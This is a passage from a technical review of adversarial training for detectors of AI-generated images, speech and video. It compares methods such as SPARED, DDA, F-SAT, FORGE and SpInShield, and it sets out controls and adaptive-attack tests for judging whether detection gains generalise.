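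Most of the improvement was on locally edited photographs, which makes sense because the detector trained on them. The original Qwen model detected 44.8% of these and the final detector 82.5%, while detection of fully generated images rose only from 95.3% to 98.3%. But the editors used to build the benchmark include Qwen-Edit, which appears to belong to the same family as the adversary, so some of the gain may come from recognising that family. Separate results for each editor would show how much. The final detector also still labels three in ten real photographs as fake.

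### Why barely edited fakes make real photographs look fake

When fooling the detector was the only goal, the editor passed the instruction check 9.6 points less often, and the median size of its changes to the image fell by 27%. It also fooled the frozen detector slightly more often. The detector trained on these edits caught 95.1% of fakes but recognised only 38.2% of real photographs as real.

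A barely edited photograph contains little evidence of editing, but training rewards the detector only for answering "fake". Training therefore reinforces whatever reasoning led to that answer, such as treating a clean, plausible scene as suspicious. Genuine photographs are often clean and plausible too, so the detector begins to reject them.

The real half of each pair should correct this habit, because the same reasoning earns nothing there. But the correction is weak when the two halves look alike. Suppose the detector can't tell them apart and answers "fake" to either with probability p. Its average reward is

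$$\tfrac12\,p+\tfrac12\,(1-p)=\tfrac12$$

for any value of p. Such a pair neither pushes the detector towards "fake" nor holds it back, so a small additional influence can decide the outcome. The detector may, for instance, pick up a faint softness that the editor leaves across the picture. It could then label both halves of a training pair correctly and still reject outside photographs that a phone or social network has smoothed. It also leaned towards "fake" already, having mislabelled four in ten real photographs before this round. During the longer training on old pairs, where the edit check played no part, real recall likewise fell from the 60s to the 40s.

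Bao and colleagues attribute the collapse to the barely edited fakes but don't test how it happens. Measuring real recall on new photographs from the same collections as the training images would help explain it. If recall stayed high on those photographs and fell only on ones from other collections, the detector would probably have learned a trace of the editor. If it fell on both, a general bias towards labelling images "fake" would be more likely.

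The check measures only whether the editor followed the instruction, so a request for a tiny change can still produce a barely edited fake. PaCo is also a neural network, so an editor trained against it for long enough might learn to pass the check without making the requested change.

### A generator that got harder to detect

Bao and colleagues also tested the detector on Holmes-Set, which contains fully generated images from ten families of generators absent from its training. Average accuracy rose from 65.7% to 84.5% after the first round, which used paired edits by an editor that had not yet trained against the detector. The two adversarial rounds that followed raised it to 90.2% and then 92.8%, so more than two thirds of the improvement came from the first round.

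In the last round, accuracy on images from one generator, Janus, fell from 86.5% to 73.1%, while accuracy on the other nine families rose. Adding ordinary detection data, including Holmes-Set's own training images, brought accuracy on Janus back to 84.3%, so the detector hadn't lost the capacity to recognise Janus images.

The drop would not have been visible from the average alone. The researchers attribute it to the all-or-nothing reward for fooling the detector, which doesn't control how difficult the fakes are for each type of generator. As the editor concentrates on the detector's current weaknesses, the training set may stop covering cues that the detector needs for Janus. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers haven't yet tried a graded reward.

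### The differences that pairing removes

Accidental differences between real and fake images misled detectors long before adversarial editors existed. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to at least 2013, when researchers noticed that the forged and untouched photographs in one dataset had different JPEG quality settings.

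Detectors can also use image size as a shortcut. Grommelt and colleagues equalised JPEG compression in GenImage and then tested detectors on real photographs of many sizes. A detector trained on 128 × 128-pixel BigGAN images recognised most photographs as real but did worse on those with a side of 100 to 150 pixels. The network resizes every image to 224 × 224 pixels, which leaves marks that reveal the original size.

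This shortcut inflated test scores. Detectors trained on Stable Diffusion did very well on Wukong, a generator whose images have the same dimensions. When Grommelt and colleagues also matched the sizes of real and fake training images, accuracy on Wukong fell by about 7 points, even though average accuracy across generators rose.

Random JPEG compression during training only partly solves the format problem, because real photographs that are already JPEG files end up compressed twice and the fakes only once. A detector can learn this difference.

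Image content also affects detectors' scores. Guillaro and colleagues tested published detectors on fakes made from two photograph collections, RAISE and COCO. With the same detector and generator, most fakes made from one collection could score as real while most from the other scored as fake.

Pairing removes such cues by giving both labels to images that share them. Let N be any property that a fake inherits from its source photograph, such as its size, subject or camera. If every photograph appears once as itself and once as a fake, then

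$$P(\text{fake}\mid N=n)=\tfrac12\quad\text{for every value } n.$$

When each real photograph is paired with one edited copy, training doesn't reward a detector for relying on a property the copy inherits, because a detector that used only that property would be right half the time. Properties that the copy doesn't inherit can still become shortcuts. For example, if the program saves real photographs as JPEG files and their edited copies as PNG files, the detector can tell them apart by file format.

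Guillaro and colleagues used their own method, B-Free, to measure the benefit of pairing. They trained the same network on several sets of fakes, always with random blur and JPEG compression. The table gives averages over ten test sets.

| How the training fakes were made | AUC | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From text descriptions of the photographs | 93.5 | 61.9 |
| By passing the photographs through an autoencoder | 94.6 | 80.7 |
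| By regenerating the photographs with a diffusion model | 94.7 | 81.4 |
| By regeneration, with replaced objects and more augmentation | 99.3 | 96.4 |

Pairing raised balanced accuracy by almost 20 points but AUC by only about one. The detector trained on text-based fakes already ranked the images nearly as well as the paired detector, but many of its scores were on the wrong side of the 0.5 threshold. Pairing seems mainly to have corrected this shift, which fits Ricker and colleagues' earlier finding that bias moves scores towards one class.

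Replacing objects improved the ranking more, raising AUC from 94.7% to between 98.0% and 99.3%, depending on the variant. Guillaro and colleagues used an inpainting model to put a new object into each scene, and in some copies they restored the original background pixels around it. This resembles the local editing in SPARED but involves no adversary, so a varied set of paired fakes can improve a detector substantially without a search for the hardest ones.

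### Paired images can still differ

*Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* (Chen, Xi and colleagues, 2025) reports a difference between real and fake images that remains even when each fake is a real photograph rebuilt by an autoencoder. JPEG compression removes fine detail from photographs, and the autoencoder puts some back, so the fakes contain more high-frequency detail than the real images. SAFE, a published detector that uses frequency information, labelled 93% of the rebuilt photographs fake, but this share dropped sharply when the researchers removed only the highest frequencies.

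Their remedy, DDA, adds two steps. It replaces the highest frequencies of the rebuilt image with those of the original photograph, then blends the two:

$$x_{\text{mix}}=r\,x_{\text{real}}+(1-r)\,x_{\text{syn}}$$

Here x_syn is the frequency-matched fake, and r is a random number between zero and a chosen maximum. That maximum has to stay well below 1, or the method would produce nearly real "fakes", as an editor without a check does.

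With the same network and training settings, these steps raised balanced accuracy from 86.2% to 95.5% on GenImage and from 62.8% to 74.3% on Chameleon. SAFE detected only 0.5% of fakes made with frequency matching, which is strong evidence that it had relied on high frequencies. High frequencies aren't always misleading, though, because upsampling also leaves genuine traces there. DDA discards both the misleading and the genuine high-frequency evidence, and its higher scores suggest that this tradeoff was worthwhile on these benchmarks.

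Pairing also can't remove the artifacts that the forgery process adds to every fake. In *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a DDA detector averaged 90.0% accuracy on diffusion models but only 72.5% on generative adversarial networks (GANs), the older family that includes ProGAN and BigGAN. They added paired fakes made by shrinking each photograph and enlarging it again with a GAN called SRGAN. Mixing the two kinds of fake worked poorly, so they trained a separate network on each and then a small module to combine them. Accuracy rose to 89.8% on GANs and 92.2% on diffusion models.

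The effect depends heavily on the pretrained network. When the newer DINOv3 replaced DINOv2, DDA alone reached 89.2% on GANs and 92.5% on diffusion models, so most of the gap disappeared without any new fakes.

SPARED may have a similar weakness because all its fakes come from one editor. If that editor subtly alters the whole picture, the detector can use the alteration to tell real from fake in every pair, and neither the pairing nor the instruction check removes it. The good results on Holmes-Set suggest that the detector has learned more than one editor's traces. The published ablations omit two tests that would check this more directly. One would restore the original pixels outside the edited region, as Nebioglu and colleagues did. The other would have the editor reproduce a photograph unchanged and see whether the detector labels the copy fake.

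### Learned noise

Pairing requires someone to know which differences to hold constant. Other recent methods try to suppress unknown shortcuts by disturbing the detector's internal features during training. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection*, do this with learned noise, in a method called PiND. A large pretrained network turns each image into features f, and a small generator produces noise to add to them:

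$$\varepsilon=\mu(f,t)+\sigma(f,t)\odot\xi,\qquad L=\ell\big(h(f),y\big)+\lambda\,\ell\big(h_{\text{noise}}(f+\varepsilon),y\big)$$

Here t encodes the correct phrase, "A real photo" or "A fake photo", and ξ is random noise that μ shifts and σ scales. One classifier, h, takes the clean features, and another, h_noise, takes the noisy ones. After training, only h is used.

PiND trains its noise generator to lower the detector's loss, so it isn't adversarial. The generator also has access to the correct label, so it could make the second classifier's task trivial by adding one pattern to real images and another to fakes. That would be a form of label leaking, though it couldn't directly help the clean classifier in tests.

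Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 88.3% without noise, 90.3% with ordinary random noise and 94.8% with PiND. It was 92.8% with a generator given the image without the label, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the label. The 94.8% came from the best value of the weight λ, 0.2. Accuracy fell to 90.7% at 0.3 and to 85.1% at 1.0, which is worse than using no noise. If the researchers chose 0.2 from these test results, the 94.8% is somewhat too high.

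The evidence that PiND suppresses shortcuts is indirect. Without noise, the training loss fell to about 0.2 within 100 steps, which the researchers interpret as shortcut learning. But a strong pretrained network might also find genuine traces of the autoencoder that quickly, especially since the training data already paired photographs with rebuilt copies. Feature plots show real and fake images further apart after PiND training, but they don't show which cue separates them.

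PiND also kept 95.2% accuracy after light JPEG compression, down from 97.4% on the original images. This suggests that the detector doesn't depend heavily on differences in compression. But the robustness tables omit the same network trained without noise, so they don't show that the noise was responsible. A stronger test would plant a known shortcut in the training images, such as a slight tint on the fakes, and measure how much each detector relied on it.

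### Adversarial features

*Combating Pattern and Content Bias* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) places the adversary inside the detector. Its method, MAFL, trains a "bias network" to predict from the detector's features which generator made an image and what the image shows. MAFL then trains the feature extractor to make these predictions fail while keeping real and fake images separable. One loss pushes the bias network's output towards equal probabilities, another draws the features of all fakes together, and a third rewards wrong predictions. Training alternates between the two networks, with three updates of the bias network for each update of the extractor.

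This doesn't require identifying a particular artefact, but the developer still has to name the broad categories to suppress and supply labels for them. Training on one generator worked noticeably worse than training on two. That fits the intended mechanism, since with one generator there are no differences between generators for the bias network to learn. But a second generator also makes the training data more varied, which could explain the improvement too.

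The basic detector, trained on ProGAN and StyleGAN, averaged 82.17% accuracy over 15 test sets. A conventional form of adversarial feature training raised this to 85.30%, and the full method raised it to 90.03%. Removing any one of the full method's three losses lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 4.6 points. These ablations show that each loss improves accuracy, but they don't show that the features no longer contain information about the generator.

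The only direct evidence of that is a set of two-dimensional plots, in which the features group by generator before the training and by real or fake afterwards. Such plots can hide information that a classifier could still extract. Defeating the bias network isn't proof either, because if it always named the wrong one of two generators, its answers would still reveal the right one. Training the bias network further should correct this, but the extractor may have learned to evade only that particular network, much as a detector with gradient masking resists a particular attack.

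Zhang and colleagues could check whether the trained features still contain the cue that identifies the generator by freezing them and training a new classifier to predict the generator. If it did much better than chance, the cue would still be there. They would then need to change the cue while leaving the signs of forgery intact, to see whether the detector's verdicts still depended on it.

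## Does adversarial training help detect synthetic speech and video?

Adversarial training has improved detectors of synthetic speech and video when the adversary could change only something specific, such as the high frequencies of a recording or the flicker of a face between frames. Two speech studies also trained detectors on unrestricted noise, which made them easier to fool in at least one important test. Simpler methods sometimes worked as well as adversarial training. Random augmentation explains nearly all of one adversarial method's improvement on clean speech, and stopping training earlier protected another speech detector about as well as adversarial training did.

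### Perturbing only the high frequencies of speech

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *I Can Hear You*, developed F-SAT (frequency-selective adversarial training) for RawNet3, a detector that takes the raw waveform as input. They removed the low frequencies from recordings and gradually raised the cutoff. Accuracy dropped markedly only when the cutoff reached about 4 kHz for real speech and 6 kHz for fake speech, so RawNet3 relied heavily on high frequencies, which an attacker can alter with little audible effect. The low frequencies alone don't carry enough information to train an effective detector, so filtering out the high ones wouldn't solve the problem.

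F-SAT uses the short-time Fourier transform, which cuts a recording into short windows and gives every frequency in each window a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position in the cycle). The attack changes only the magnitudes between 4 and 8 kHz:

$$x'=\mathrm{ISTFT}\big[(|X|+D\delta)\,e^{i\varphi}\big]$$

X is the short-time Fourier transform of the recording x, φ is its phase, and δ is the perturbation. The mask D is 1 between 4 and 8 kHz and 0 elsewhere, and ISTFT converts the result back to a waveform. The attack computes δ in two gradient steps, as in PGD, and does not change the lower frequencies or any of the phases. In training, the loss on the attacked copy has a tenth of the weight of the loss on the clean one.

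Training on a new set of 1.3 million recordings, without adversarial training, improved results on recordings from unfamiliar sources by 33%. Zhang and colleagues report that F-SAT improved results by 30.4% against attacks on the frequency spectrum and by 18.3% against attacks on the waveform, which F-SAT didn't use in training. The table shows RawNet3's percentage accuracy on real speech, then on fake speech, after training on the new dataset.

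| Training | Clean | Waveform attack | Frequency attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 96.1 / 75.9 | 97.9 / 3.5 | 80.4 / 8.3 |
| Random augmentation | 97.6 / 94.7 | 74.7 / 66.1 | 63.0 / 57.3 |
| Random augmentation and waveform attacks | 94.7 / 82.5 | 87.1 / 12.4 | 66.5 / 15.2 |
| Random augmentation and F-SAT | 97.5 / 96.4 | 90.2 / 88.0 | 93.3 / 91.5 |

The two gains must be in percentage points. Compared with random augmentation alone, F-SAT raises the average of real and fake accuracy by about 32 points under frequency attacks and 19 under the waveform attack, which are relative gains of 54% and 27%.

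Random augmentation usually applied one random distortion, such as noise, filtering or time stretching, to each recording. It raised accuracy on clean fakes by 18.8 points, and F-SAT added 1.7. Augmentation also protected well against attackers without access to the detector. When the waveform attack was generated using a different network, RawNet3 detected 17.3% of attacked fakes after ordinary training, 91.7% after random augmentation and 96.4% with both augmentation and F-SAT.

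When an attacker has the detector's weights, F-SAT protects mostly against attacks in the frequency band it trains on. With five attack steps instead of two, an attack within that band, 4 to 8 kHz, left accuracy at 96.2% on real speech and 93.4% on fakes. An attack on the whole range from 0 to 8 kHz reduced accuracy to 63.8% and 69.4%. Widening the training band to cover the whole range lowered accuracy on clean fakes from 96.4% to 81.8%.

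Adversarial training on the waveform produced worse results than training without it, even against waveform attacks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these attacks disrupt too many of the features that separate real from fake speech. Perturbing the phase of high frequencies during training also substantially lowered accuracy on clean audio. They suspect that the detector overfitted to artefacts of the phase perturbation, much as Serrano and colleagues suspected with face detectors.

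High frequencies may not be the right target for every speech detector. *SONAR* (2025) tested the internal features of two other detectors on recordings with everything below 4 kHz removed. A simple classifier trained on these features had equal error rates of about 30% and 33%. The equal error rate is the error at the threshold where a detector misclassifies real and fake samples equally often. The paper concludes that ordinary detectors rely mainly on low frequencies. The two findings can both be true because the detectors and training data differ. Developers would need to check which frequencies their detector uses before choosing a band to target.

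### Worst-case filters and real-world recordings

Adversarial training for speech detectors predates F-SAT. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Audio DeepFake Detection* (2022) reported a version that generalised well. In the most careful test so far, *Training Speech Deepfake Detectors Against Worst-Case Filters* (2026), Alavi fixed the main hypotheses and tests before seeing the results.

The attack in this study, Malafide, learns one short filter that changes the balance of frequencies in a recording and applies it to every fake. Alavi's defence trains the detector on a bank of eight such filters, each of the form

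$$h=\text{impulse}+v,\qquad \|v\|_2^2\le\epsilon$$

The impulse passes the sound through unchanged, v adds the distortion, and ε here limits the distortion's total energy. After each training step, the filters change slightly to raise the current detector's loss. Four are trained to make fakes sound real and four to make real speech sound fake, but training applies all eight to both real and fake speech. The detector can't infer the label from the choice of filter, which removes one route to label leaking.

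The table gives equal error rates in percent (lower is better), averaged over five training runs. ASVspoof 2019 is the dataset used in training, and In-the-Wild contains recordings found online.

| Training | ASVspoof 2019, attacked | In-the-Wild, attacked | In-the-Wild, clean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 14.0 | 37.2 | 11.0 |
| With random filters | 8.7 | 36.7 | 13.2 |
| With worst-case filters | 5.1 | 27.8 | 13.1 |
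| With adversarial noise | 6.4 | 44.9 | 11.5 |

Alavi's first preregistered comparison found no advantage to training with worst-case filters over random ones. The second used smaller distortions and ten training runs. On attacked In-the-Wild recordings, detectors trained with worst-case filters had an error rate of 28.7%, compared with 36.7% for those trained with random filters, and did better in nine of the ten runs. The comparisons with standard training and adversarial noise are exploratory, and Alavi tried only one untuned version of the noise.

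A detector could resist this attack by calling all filtered speech fake. To test for this, Alavi also applied the attack filter to real speech. The error rate was 24.7% with worst-case training and 25.5% with random-filter training. This rules out the possibility that the detector was calling all filtered speech fake, which would have raised the error. It also suggests that worst-case training makes the detector hardly any better at telling filtered real speech from filtered fakes. Worst-case training seems to help because it makes the detector's scores shift less when speech is filtered.

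Changing how the checkpoint (the saved version of the detector the developer keeps) is chosen worked about as well. Alavi normally chose it using fakes from the same synthesis systems as the training data. Using fakes from other systems instead led to much earlier checkpoints, usually from the first or second pass through the data. In a validation study with three runs, this cut the standard detector's error under attack from 47.4% to 18.3%, compared with 19.5% for worst-case filters under the same rule. On clean speech, the standard detector made half as many errors. Alavi hasn't yet tried this rule on the main test sets, and part of the gain may be specific to the validation data, but the result is a strong reason to tune the standard detector before adding an adversary.

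In *Robust Workflow Generation via Adversarial Learning for Audio Deepfake Detection*, Li, Chen and Wei (2026) train the system that chooses among detectors and leave the detectors unchanged. A language model decides which detectors to run on a recording, while an adversary learns which everyday distortions cause the most errors. The system averaged 95% accuracy on eight other datasets, compared with 92% without the adversary. The best single detectors reached 97%.

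### Hiding which generator made a video

In *Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) start by observing that a video detector's features reveal which generator made a clip. They froze an ordinary detector and trained a simple classifier on its features, using five clips from each of ten generators. The classifier identified the right generator 73.9% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

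Their method, FORGE, uses CLIP to turn eight frames into tokens, which are lists of numbers that each represent a small patch. One classifier uses the tokens to predict real or fake, and another predicts the generator. FORGE gives each token $h_i$ a score:

$$s_i=\left\|\frac{\partial L_{\text{gen}}}{\partial h_i}\right\|_2-\alpha\left\|\frac{\partial L_{\text{det}}}{\partial h_i}\right\|_2$$

The first term is large when a small change to the token would strongly affect the generator prediction, and the second when it would strongly affect the real-or-fake prediction. A small network learns to predict these scores, and FORGE perturbs the 10% of tokens with the highest predicted scores, in the direction that most changes the generator classifier's output. The weight α grows during training, so FORGE increasingly avoids perturbing tokens that matter for the real-or-fake prediction. The detector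 trains on clean and perturbed tokens, with a penalty when its outputs for the two differ. Unlike PGD, FORGE doesn't choose perturbations to make the detector confuse real and fake.

Zhou and colleagues trained FORGE and eight other detectors on ten generators and tested them on 29 sets of clips that weren't in the training data. They report F1, which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of "fake" verdicts that are correct. FORGE averaged 92.6%, and the best rival, UNITE, averaged 87.3%. On the 18 test sets that didn't come from newer or older versions of the training generators, FORGE led by 90.5% to 84.7%. Its results were uneven, with an F1 of only 67.8% on Sora 2, where one rival reached 70.9%.

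The ablations, averaged over all 29 sets, support the way FORGE chooses its targets.

| Variant | F1 |
| --- | --- |
| No adversary | 85.62 |
| Perturb random tokens | 86.03 |
| Ignore whether the detector needs a token (α = 0) | 85.49 |
| Make all features uninformative about the generator | 87.34 |
| Full method without the consistency penalty | 90.10 |
| Full method with α fixed at 0.75 | 90.85 |
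| Full method | 92.62 |

Perturbing the tokens that best identify the generator doesn't help if the detector also relies on them, which suggests that traces of a generator and evidence of forgery overlap. After training with FORGE, the simple classifier's accuracy at identifying the generator fell to 43.4%, so the features contain less information about the generator, but still a substantial amount.

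Removing differences between generators can't remove a cue that all the fakes share. All the real videos used in training and testing came from one collection, Vript, so classifying videos as fake when they don't look like Vript would help on every test set. If the Sora 2 set is roughly balanced, the published scores imply that FORGE recognised about 98% of the real videos but missed nearly half of the fakes, which is some reason for concern. Testing on real videos from other collections would show whether the high recall on real videos is specific to Vript.

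Zhou and colleagues checked for compression cues by re-encoding real and fake videos the same way. Average AUC across five test sets was between 87.7% and 90.1%, depending on the strength of compression. On one of these sets, MuSeV, AUC was at most 66.0%, although accuracy on the original files had been 79.4%. AUC is usually at least as high as accuracy on a balanced set, so re-encoding may have removed a cue that FORGE was using there. The AUC on the original files would show whether performance fell after re-encoding.

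### Training against changes in flicker

*Exposing and Mitigating Temporal Attack in Deepfake Video Detection* (Gu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies how brightness varies over time in face forgeries. Its method, SpInShield, divides the face into 64 patches and applies a Fourier transform to each patch's brightness over 16 frames. The amplitude at each frequency shows how strongly brightness varies at that rate, and the phase shows when the variations occur. Removing a narrow band of frequencies lowered the AUC of existing detectors by up to 41%, which suggests that these detectors depended on fragile amplitude patterns.

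During training, a small network G changes the amplitudes A while leaving the phases alone:

$$\hat A=A\cdot\exp\big(0.6\,\tanh G(A)\big)$$

The formula limits each amplitude to between 0.55 and 1.82 times its original value. G learns to raise the detector's loss, while the detector learns to label the original and altered clips correctly and give both the same answer. A further loss discourages features that reveal whether G has altered a clip, which is meant to keep the detector from learning to recognize the attack instead of the forgery.

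Gu and colleagues trained on FaceForensics++ and tested on six other datasets. The table gives average AUC. For the pixel attacks, they compared SpInShield with only one other detector.

| Test | SpInShield | Best other detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered videos | 93.3 | 91.7 |
| Four hand-made amplitude changes | 88.9 | 67.6 |
| Upload to YouTube and TikTok, then download | 89.9 | 83.1 |
| Repeated heavy compression | 83.3 | 75.4 |
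| Adaptive amplitude attack | 66.0 | 59.5 |
| Pixel-level PGD, 2/255 | 79.2 | 67.3 |
| Pixel-level PGD, 4/255 | 65.0 | 57.1 |

SpInShield leads on all the tested attacks that differ from the one used in training. But its most prominent result, a lead of 21.3 points, comes from the hand-made changes, which alter amplitudes and preserve phases as the training attack does. Its lead is about 7 to 8 points after platform processing or heavy compression and 8 to 12 points against pixel attacks.

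The training adversary, G, is far from the worst case. The adaptive attack cut AUC from 93.3% to 66.0%, even though it could change the logarithm of each amplitude by at most 0.5, compared with 0.6 in training. G must make its changes in a single pass, while the attack searches separately for each video and restarts ten times.

A control experiment suggests that the adversary still matters. When Gu and colleagues replaced G with random amplitude changes that had the same average and spread at each frequency, and kept everything else the same, average AUC under the hand-made changes fell from 88.9% to 78.4%. They report no such control for unaltered or compressed videos, where the extra training copy and the consistency losses might explain more of the gain.

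### How speech and video compare with images

The speech and video results agree most clearly on adversarial noise. In Alavi's study, training with it more than halved the error under attack on the familiar dataset but raised it on In-the-Wild. Similarly, attacks on face detectors succeeded less often on FaceForensics++ but, in many cases, more often on Celeb-DF. Speech and video also support the earlier finding that the type of perturbation matters, since adversarial blur helped face detectors more than additive noise did. The video evidence is stronger on whether the adversary itself is responsible, because both video studies include random controls, which the blur study lacked.

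It is too early to say whether adversarial training makes speech and video detectors collapse, as it did some image detectors. RawNet3 still recognised 82.5% of clean fakes after training on waveform attacks, but the limits on the size of the attacks aren't comparable between audio and images. The waveform attack in the tests could change each audio sample by only 0.0001, on a scale that normally runs from −1 to 1, whereas a change of 8/255 in an image is about 3% of its brightness range. Neither video study trained a detector with ordinary pixel-level PGD. SpInShield's results cover only manipulated faces, and Gu and colleagues leave open whether fully generated videos have the same weakness in their flicker.

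## What evidence would show that a gain generalises?

A detector's score can rise after adversarial training because the detector has learned better signs of forgery, but also because it was trained on more data or for longer, learned to recognise the attack, or benefited from chance variation between training runs. Showing that a gain generalises requires ruling out these other explanations with matched training runs, perturbed real files, and attacks and forgeries of kinds absent from training. Showing that the detector resists attackers also requires testing the finished version against new attacks designed to fool it. No study described so far does all of this.

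### Controls during training

To find out whether the adversary caused the gain, a developer can train comparison detectors that get everything except the adversary.

| Comparison | Rival explanation | Result that counts against the method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal number of extra ordinary samples | More data caused the gain | Ordinary samples help about as much |
| Random noise of equal size | Any perturbation would have helped | Random noise helps about as much |
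| Tuned blur, compression, resizing and noise | The baseline had weak augmentation | The best ordinary mixture matches the method |
| Equal computation | Longer training caused the gain | The standard detector catches up with more passes |
| Several runs of every version | Chance | The gain is no larger than the differences between runs |

Random noise is the weakest of these controls, as the linear example showed. A stricter control adds to each image an adversarial perturbation computed for a different image. This keeps the perturbations' size and texture and the computation needed to make them, but they no longer target the weaknesses specific to each image. The developer should draw the other image from either class at random, since perturbations from the same class could still reveal the label. If the swapped perturbations work as well, the gain didn't come from targeting each image's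 weaknesses.

A study can also make the test harder by giving the comparison runs a larger training budget than the method it is evaluating. In SPARED, two of the comparison runs had several times the method's budget.

The number of runs matters most when gains are small. Suppose a detector's AUC varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or 2.8 points, so a gain of 2 or 3 points means little. With n runs of each version, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages is

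$$2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{n}}$$

which is 1.3 points for five runs and 0.9 for ten.

Many test results can't replace repeated training. Mamede and colleagues had 3,540 pairs of source and target detectors for each attack, but all the pairs came from the same 60 detectors. They therefore estimated their uncertainty by leaving out one detector at a time and recalculating, instead of treating the pairs as independent. They trained each detector only once, so these estimates don't cover variation between training runs.

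### Which cue did the detector learn?

Tests of an adversarially trained detector should report recall separately for clean real files, clean fakes, attacked real files and attacked fakes. High recall on attacked fakes but low recall on attacked real files suggests that the detector treats perturbations as a sign of forgery.

An average can mask large differences between results, as Mavali and colleagues showed when they attacked the commercial detector Hive on 100 images from the Chameleon benchmark, using perturbations crafted on other detectors.

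| Budget | Fake recall | Real recall | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4/255 | 72.0 | 82.0 | 77.0 |
| 8/255 | 82.0 | 69.4 | 75.7 |

Doubling the attack budget barely changed accuracy, but it moved errors from fakes to real photographs. Mavali and colleagues suggest that strong noise resembles the traces that image generators leave. With about 50 images per class, the 10-point rise in recall on fakes is only about five images, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, a test that attacked only fakes would have made the stronger attack look less harmful than the weaker one.

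Harmless changes can show whether a detector has learned a broader shortcut, treating any sign of processing as evidence of a fake. The developer adds the same random noise, mild blur or recompression to real and fake images. If the scores for both move towards "fake", the detector has the kind of bias that Ricker and colleagues found with compression. If the adversarially trained detector labels more of the altered real photographs as fake than the standard detector does, that counts against adversarial training.

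To test for label leaking, the developer can give the attack program the wrong labels. The program then makes fakes look more fake and real images look more real, so a detector that uses signs of forgery should do at least as well as on clean files. A detector that infers the label from the perturbation should do worse. In the linear example, a helpful change of 8 levels moves a clean fake from +10,000 to +90,000, and the retrained rule, which reverses extreme scores, classifies it as real. The developer should compute these perturbations the same way as the training attacks, since the detector may have learned only that procedure's artefacts. This test is worth running when a detector is more accurate on attacked files than on clean ones, as several described earlier were.

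### Leaving out attacks, forgeries and datasets

Testing a detector on the attack used in training can't show whether it resists attacks in general or only that one. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise against relying on such tests, even when the training attack is the strongest one known. They also point out that some attacks with different names are nearly identical. BIM, for example, is PGD without the random starting point, so PGD is not really a new attack for a detector trained on BIM.

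A developer should therefore leave whole families of attack out of training and test the detector on them. One family follows gradients within a limit on pixel changes, as FGSM, BIM and PGD do. Others search without gradients, look for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, or alter the generator itself. If an omitted family succeeds about as often as it did before adversarial training, the detector has probably learned artefacts of the training attacks. In the deepfake benchmark, omitted attacks still succeeded about a third of the time on familiar videos. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about neural networks in general, describing adversarial training as a defence that still holds up in tests but doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack.

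To show that a detector catches unseen forgeries, developers need to test it on clean fakes from forgery methods and datasets left out of training. These are separate tests, and the clean results of Mamede and colleagues show that running only one can miss part of the problem. Their training data came from a collection that groups 40 forgery methods into four families: face swapping, reenactment (transferring expressions or movements), editing and the synthesis of whole faces. Detectors trained on one family averaged an AUC of 93.1% on new images from that family. On a mixture of all four families, the average for all 60 detectors was 75.3%, even though 12 of them had trained on the full mixture. When the real images also came from a different dataset, the average was 62.6%.

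The developer must also not use the omitted data to choose the checkpoint, the augmentation settings or the decision threshold. Otherwise, a method can look general because the developer picked the version that happened to suit the test.

Testing on one recent dataset isn't enough to show that a gain generalises. *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (2026), which introduced the GenD detector, used 14 datasets released between 2019 and 2025 and found that newer ones weren't consistently harder. The test datasets should also contain different cues. If every test video contains a pasted face, good results may only show that the detector finds seams. If the gain disappears on wholly generated faces, that would be evidence against a claim that it generalises to unseen forgeries in general, though the detector might still be useful for face swaps.

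### Attacking the finished detector

A claim that a detector resists attackers needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and limits. For example, the attacker may want a fake to pass as real, know the detector's weights, and be able to change each pixel by at most 8/255. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. Without a threat model, a developer can dismiss any successful attack as outside the claim.

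The developer then computes new attacks against the defended detector to check whether it resists more than the old examples crafted on its predecessor. If the new attacks succeed as often as attacks on an undefended detector, the apparent protection came from testing with old examples.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on a form of gradient masking, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. PGD adversarial training was an exception, as the trained model still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under perturbations of up to about 8/255. A model trained on both one-step attacks and examples crafted on an earlier model classified 15% correctly under perturbations half that size.

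Developers responded by testing adaptive attacks themselves, but their tests often missed weaknesses. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen newer defences, nearly all of which had come with adaptive tests. The developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues also found that combining a new defence with adversarial training often gave less robustness than adversarial training alone, because the training attack was too weak. The same could happen to a detector that combines adversarial training with extra filtering or random cropping.

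The attack has to cover the whole detector, including any processing before the network. Some steps, such as rounding, have no useful gradient, so the attacker can run them normally but use a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. For random crops or noise, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. A defence that works only until an attacker uses these methods has made the detector's weaknesses harder to find without removing them.

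The developer should also test at several budgets, because testing only at 8/255 can miss partial protection at smaller budgets, while testing only at 1/255 can make a fragile detector look safe. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports results across a range of budgets for three detectors that compare an image with a rebuilt copy. Their AUC generally fell to 50% or below at a budget of 3/255 or 4/255. One of the three resisted the attacks better than the others, which a test at a single large budget could have hidden.

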